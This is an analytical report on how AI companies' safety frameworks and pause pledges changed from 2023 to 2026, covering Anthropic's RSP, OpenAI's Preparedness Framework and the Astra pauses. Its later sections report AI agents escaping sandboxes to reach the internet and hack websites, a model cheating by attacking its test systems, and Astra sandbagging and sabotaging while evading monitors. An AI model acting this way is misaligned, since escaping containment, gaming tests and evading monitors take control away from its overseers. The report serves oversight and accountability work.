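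Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The indicators partly reflect this position. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two can't have moved the scores much, since there are 35 others, but a panel of experts less worried about existential risk would probably have graded that area more leniently, raising every company's average.

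The index's factual findings are more useful than its grades for judging compliance with the Seoul commitments. Only one of its 37 indicators directly concerns those commitments, and the grades reflect the reviewers' views, whereas anyone can check whether a company has published a framework or changed the wording of a promise.

### Did companies weaken their pause pledges?

The index's most serious finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic moved from a firm commitment to pause towards a promise to consider it, depending partly on its competitors, and OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements if rivals behaved differently. The other two companies' frameworks broadly support the finding, though each case is less clear-cut than the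 index's summary suggests.

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development or, as an alternative to pausing, take additional steps such as more precise testing. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists three more versions in the following two years. In the second version, published six days before the Seoul deadline, Google DeepMind warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

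Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaces the hold with conditions under which Google will consider a risk acceptable. When a model crosses a threshold for misuse, Google may consider the capabilities of other publicly available models. The framework's rationale is that releasing another model probably adds little risk if those already available are just as capable and have few safeguards. Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

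This reasoning has some force, because withholding a second model protects few people if its dangerous ability is already freely available. But when several companies reason this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify weakening its own, and the first company to release carelessly lowers the standard for everyone. The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do; its thresholds concern the risks that a company's own model poses.

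The index's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its pause commitments. That is a little too strong, since version 3.1 still allows Google to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, which implies holding back a model that fails. But Google no longer states this in its rules for accepting risk, and it has given itself more ways to pass. The framework became stricter in other respects. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, Google now tracks some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

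In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply a table of measures. The corresponding sentence in the replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, commits Meta only to applying the table of measures. Earlier in the new document, Meta makes a softer promise that it would develop or deploy such a model once it has put safeguards in place and validated them.

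Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new document "significantly updated and more rigorous", and parts of it are. The old threshold applied to models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could have discounted a danger that other tools also posed. The new one applies to any model that would "substantially contribute" to one. Google moved in the opposite direction on this point. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers and promised a safety report with each frontier release. However, it weakened its pause pledge, which was the part most likely to cost it money.

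None of these revisions clearly breaches the Seoul commitments, because one clause allows companies' approaches to evolve. That clause also requires companies to give their reasons in public, and a company has hardly done that if it calls its new version more rigorous without mentioning that it deleted a promise to stop. The index's reviewers worried more about what comes next. They argued that if every company's restraint depends on its competitors, strict safeguards become optional for all of them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if other companies in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

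### Newer pledges

Governments have continued to obtain pledges from the same companies. *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026) reports that by early October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The commitment gives outside auditors and company boards a role in oversight, which would fill a gap that the index's reviewers found even among the leading companies. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Both pledges are too recent to have a record of compliance.

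## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It was the first safety framework from any AI company and has been in use the longest. Anthropic has revised it eight times since and dropped the pause pledge in February 2026.

### Safety levels and the pause pledge

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for more dangerous models, such as those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic defined both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards more powerful models would need. If it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling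 Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The pledge had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, reports that in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that extended the exception to cases where even a single rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it said it would then press the US government to regulate.

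The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the policy developed.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Longer interval between full rounds of tests; new threshold for models that speed up AI research; less detailed rules for tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two; no more promise to define each level's tests in advance |
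| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the pause pledge |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Research threshold clarified; statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
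| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed to see unredacted risk reports |

### Lapses in the first year

With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0, which listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without first amending the policy, as was arguably required. Some tests omitted standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required between a tested model and a dangerous one.

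Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. None of the lapses sounds dangerous, and outsiders would probably never have learned of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules it had broken, extending the testing interval to six months and dropping the sixfold margin. Both changes are defensible, since rushed tests can miss things and Anthropic had no reliable way to measure the margin, but a company can always return to compliance by relaxing the rules it breaks.

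### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025. The threshold for these safeguards was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its new model was low, though it had not shown that the model had reached the threshold.

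The protection against misuse relies mainly on classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic's plans, published in 2024, described a classifier that would rescore an answer continually as the model wrote it. Slower monitoring would back up this classifier, with a cheap model scanning conversations and passing suspicious ones to a stronger model. Anthropic would also patch newly discovered jailbreaks quickly and vet customers, such as safety testers, who needed looser restrictions.

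The security measures protect the model weights. One of the main ones limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. A frontier model's weights are very large, so under this limit a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be more likely to be caught.

On May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to stop. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

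That argument is reasonable up to a point, but one insider who leaked the weights online could give many people a model without safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because the same argument could have been made months earlier.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of the RSP, has since described confusion inside the company about whether ASL-3 security had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Some people believed it did, a standard he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, while others believed it did not. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If the first group had read the old text correctly, Anthropic could keep its promise in May 2025 only because it had just weakened that promise.

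### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's account, published the day version 3.0 came out, is the most detailed insider evidence about whether any AI safety framework has had an effect. He is far from neutral, since he works at Anthropic, had pushed for the revision for about a year, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. He also helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments.

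Karnofsky calls resistance to jailbreaks a partial success. He believes Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Getting the classifiers to work also took help from many busy teams, some of which had to keep running costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, or persuade partner companies to use the same safeguards. Because of the RSP, all of them knew this was a company goal. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

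He also describes a smaller effect of having to publish. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to loosen one would be reminded that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

He thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work faster, which he considers good. But it also focused attention on the theft of model weights and on a few prominent measures, perhaps at the expense of the many small, dull improvements that a company needs to be secure in general.

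Karnofsky's most serious criticism concerns preparation for ASL-4 and ASL-5. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require defences against state-backed attackers by then. He saw no plausible way to build those defences in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

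This admission embarrasses Anthropic, but it also supports his case for the revision, so it can't count simply as testimony against interest. Another of Anthropic's statements gives the admission some support. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, and so had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Commercial pressure can influence such judgements especially easily. To its credit, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

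The claim about jailbreaks has the opposite weakness, because it flatters both Anthropic and the policy that Karnofsky helped to invent. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. Anthropic (2026) notes that other companies have built similar classifiers and attributes this to the policy's influence. The similar classifiers could equally be evidence that Anthropic would have built its own without the policy. Still, Karnofsky names a specific safeguard and explains how the promise led people to build it, which is much more than the White House signatories offered.

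According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later Anthropic document, the classifiers also had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed, and that led it to revise its past assessment of the risk from known types of weapon. If the gap fell between the activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 and the report in August 2026, it must have been open in February 2026, when Anthropic listed the classifiers among the policy's successes. For most of a year, Anthropic was wrong about whether its best-known safeguard was fully working, though how much this mattered depends on what went unscreened.

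### Version 3.0

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own promises are fairly modest. It will keep its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3. The more ambitious measures, including security against most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

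Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with more openness. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report on its released models and its riskier internal ones, estimating the danger and explaining why it is going ahead. It must obtain an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

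Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model past that research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. Karnofsky regards these promises as signals of intent, with little upside or downside.

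Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act, but the evidence has been ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but even a lengthy laboratory trial hasn't shown that the risk is high. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

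Anthropic suggested that the higher levels might be impossible, citing a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that its top security standard, Level 5, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund identify the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations as Level 4, and RAND's finding doesn't show that Level 4 is impossible. Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic could not have met the standard in time without slowing down drastically is more relevant, but Anthropic had promised to accept such a slowdown.

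### The dispute over the pause pledge

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They expected less alarm over a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk but justifies release. They also pointed out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not follow. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

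They came round to a more favourable view, mainly because they thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would make Anthropic more transparent. Losing the pledge also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought Anthropic would fall behind if it honoured the pledge, and would have a reason to play down the risk it was adding if it used the exception. They preferred a company that admitted its limits to one that made a promise it wouldn't keep. But they thought Anthropic could have made more firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before each release above some level of capability.

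Many people had taken the pledge as binding, and some no longer trust Anthropic's promises. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for it. He says he had always seen the RSP as a first draft, and would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had known people would treat it as sacred. One reader of his post replied that the weakened commitments were no surprise. The reader was disappointed mainly by Karnofsky's attitude to regulation, which they saw as shirking responsibility.

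Other critics asked why Anthropic didn't wait until the pledge was about to bind, in case the safeguards turned out to be achievable. Karnofsky answered that the old policy was already distorting daily decisions, and that abandoning a promise at the last moment would set a worse example than revising it on principle. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic was the first to defect from a deal that others might have kept. He said that some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that governments would probably dismiss it as a false alarm because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous.

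Nobody has tested that prediction, and Williams and Freund predicted the opposite, that a pause could have credibly signaled that the risks were serious. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies said that a company that went ahead because its rivals were reckless should explicitly tell its staff, its board and governments that its development was no longer safe. Anthropic could have taken this middle course by keeping its pledge and using the exception. Karnofsky thought that if it did, probably nobody would react and other developers would conclude that such promises are easy to scrap.

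People at Anthropic also debated whether goals would motivate anyone without the threat of a pause. Karnofsky thinks they will, because most of the old policy's effect came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders backed a public goal. He compares it to running faster when chasing a personal record than a world record. His main example of success is the ASL-3 classifiers, but when Anthropic built them, it had both an achievable goal and a promise not to release a sufficiently dangerous model without them. Version 3.0 keeps achievable goals but removes that promise, and it's unclear from ASL-3 whether the goal or the promise motivated the work.

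### Was the revision a breach?

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy did not breach the policy as written. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and, by its own account, never had a model that required a pause. It also announced the change openly and explained it at length, as companies that change their approach are expected to do under the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta were much less open when they weakened their pledges.

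People want an if-then commitment mainly because they expect the company to be tempted later, and a promise it can drop when that happens is only a statement of its current intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, concludes that he can no longer take such documents literally. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold. He would also expect a company to act on an obvious danger that fell outside its definitions, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. But he thinks companies should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems not to count, "because that is what commitments are for". He doesn't oppose every loosening, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

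By that measure, the insider exclusion of May 2025 looks worse than version 3.0, though it attracted less attention. Anthropic made the exclusion just before the standard took effect, whereas version 3.0 came when Anthropic's leaders estimated that the thresholds implying a pause were perhaps two years away. Anthropic did remove the lower research threshold two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out having crossed it, but crossing it mainly required a written case that Anthropic had the risks under control.

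So Anthropic complied, but its commitment became much weaker. It is less clear how much effect was lost. If Anthropic would never have paused, the pledge to pause could only have worked by pushing people to finish safeguards in time. It apparently did so for ASL-3. Karnofsky reports that for the higher levels it led to long-shot projects and pressure on risk assessments.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic has kept to its new schedule. It published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 in February 2026 and its second, 186 pages long, on August 14, just inside the six-month limit. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

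In the second report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was also less sure than before that the risk from automated research was low, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote that he had been wrong. Anthropic had disclosed problems that it could have hidden, including agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. It also described an internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released.

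He was less impressed by the arguments that the risk was low, such as the argument that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a model behaving badly. He pointed out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Karnofsky had predicted that honest assessment would be easier once a bad result no longer implied a pause. He may be right, but removing the prospect of a pause did not by itself produce good evidence.

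No rule required Anthropic to submit to that review. METR's *Updates* also lists reviews, published in October and November, of two sections of the August report. Anthropic has thus submitted to more outside review than it promised, but it weakened an internal check in version 3.4. It used to give the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it guarantees only that at least 200 employees will receive it, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

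### Progress on the Roadmap

Anthropic keeps a dated log of its progress, and its *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals it has completed or changed. Outsiders can therefore see what it altered, which is possible with few other companies' revisions. The table shows the status as of October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two launched; both broadly completed on September 30, one after Anthropic postponed an interim date |
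| Study how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Outperform outside hackers at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Under way |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Under way |
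| Make most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Under way |

Anthropic also counted a published policy framework as meeting a goal to write a roadmap for lawmakers.

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success, because Anthropic had set a test in advance. It compared an automated attacker with participants in its bug bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. The automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and it took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. This shows that Anthropic has become better at finding flaws in its defences, which is useful only if it then fixes them.

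Anthropic was more lenient with itself on other goals. It moved the interim deadline for a prototype of a highly secure research environment from May to September to work on more urgent security improvements. It then declared the project broadly achieved, although it had put little work into the physical security that the goal included. Anthropic fell further short of its Constitution goal, named after the document that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. It had promised to check samples of training data against the document and to test its alignment arguments thoroughly. It stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed, and admitted that it had tested its arguments less extensively than it intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the deadline.

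Most of these decisions are sensible, and Anthropic disclosed them. But the company sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides which ones to drop. Williams and Freund had identified this weakness in February.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

The most promising answer to that weakness came on October 15, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment the month before, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that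 Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive details.

On November 5, METR published its first major assessment from this work, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, test results and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

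METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and found uncertainty that readers of the public version could not have discovered. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and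 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

But the public still has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, but let METR share its main conclusions about risk. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but refused to give the committee the full version.

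The secrecy matters because METR's estimate is close to the RSP's threshold for automated research. Since July, Anthropic has defined one way of crossing it as a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI and likely to lead to still faster progress. METR used a different baseline and a narrower range of tasks, so its result doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has, it must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and must delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before. In the December letter, White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but did not say whether Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

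## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its 2026 pauses

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, before any of its models had triggered it. OpenAI kept a similar rule in its Preparedness Framework. Less than six months later, one of its models appeared to trigger that rule, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice between July and October. These pauses are the best test so far of whether a company will slow down when its framework requires it to. But each pause also followed a security failure, so it is hard to tell whether the framework or the failures caused them.

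### How the framework works

OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, by which the company means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
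| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
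| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The framework describes safeguards for High models in detail but none for Critical ones. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

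A panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. That person can accept risks the panel would not, or decide without the panel. Only the board of directors, whose safety committee oversees these decisions, can reverse them. The panel therefore offers little protection against a chief executive determined to release a model. However, OpenAI must document the panel's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations.

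### Changes since 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and later listed it, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), as progress on promises made at the international summits. That version had four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

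In April 2025 OpenAI removed the framework's two lower levels, which it said had played no practical part. It stopped tracking persuasion (a model's power to change people's beliefs) and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. It also began to require a separate report on each model's safeguards. Until then it had judged safeguards by repeating its tests for dangerous abilities on the model with the safeguards in place, a method it now called flawed.

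The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is stricter than Google DeepMind's later clause, under which Google need only match its rivals' security, though keeping safeguards stronger than a rival's requires very little if the rival has almost none.

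Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also weighs the risk that other companies' models already pose. The duty to announce a change does not clearly apply to this routine judgement, so a rival's carelessness could lower OpenAI's standard without anyone outside the company knowing.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar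 with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

The percentage is hard to check. It applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the promised amount is fixed and becomes a smaller share of the company's total as it acquires more chips. OpenAI did not say how it would spread that amount over the four years or what work would count. The period runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep the promise through alignment research elsewhere in the company. But the team meant to receive the computing power apparently did not get enough of it, and OpenAI disbanded the team within the first year.

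### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was already dealing with a serious incident that did not involve Astra. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

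The April 2025 version of the framework appears to have still applied, since OpenAI quoted its definition of Critical almost word for word. The table compares that version's text with what the company did.

| What the framework contained | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| An expectation that OpenAI would update the framework before any model reached Critical | Was still planning the update on August 18 |
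| A halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused only the Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated and monitored Astra's training more strictly, and held back some large training runs |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Judged the safeguards sufficient on September 1 and released Astra on September 3 |

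OpenAI did not break a promise by missing the update, because it had only stated an expectation. But it had written the second version partly to prepare for models like Astra, and it still had not published a Critical standard when such a model arrived.

Whether OpenAI complied with the requirement to halt development is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework required a "halt", but OpenAI did not halt development. On August 18 it wrote that some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

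OpenAI's best defence is that the duty to halt applied only until it had specified Critical safeguards. On August 7 it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection for the model weights, and monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent. If that list was the Critical standard, the duty ended almost as soon as it began. This reading is plausible, but it makes the clause very weak. A company could satisfy it by writing a list, and outsiders could not show that the list was inadequate, because the framework does not define a Critical standard.

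OpenAI deserves credit for imposing the restrictions when it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating with strong evidence. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it.

OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group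 of testers.

These are large improvements, but the framework gives no figure for a sufficient safeguard, so they don't show whether OpenAI complied. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Monitoring was one of the main protections OpenAI had added for Astra. The company noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. That makes the weakness less urgent, but it also means that OpenAI is relying more on the model's good behaviour.

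### The two-week pause

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the disclosure, and the company restarted it on August 28.

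OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and expand its monitoring. Before the break-in, it had monitored what it considered the riskiest work but not every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff at once. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

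### The September pause

That rule was soon tested, on September 20, when an AI agent in a training run reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the agent a stored copy of the web to search. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

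OpenAI had a safety case for this training, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work was safe enough. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. If that figure is right and the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed by about two hours the deadline it had set a month earlier.

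After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming the repair and testing the system further. The pause ended on October 1, eleven days after the breach.

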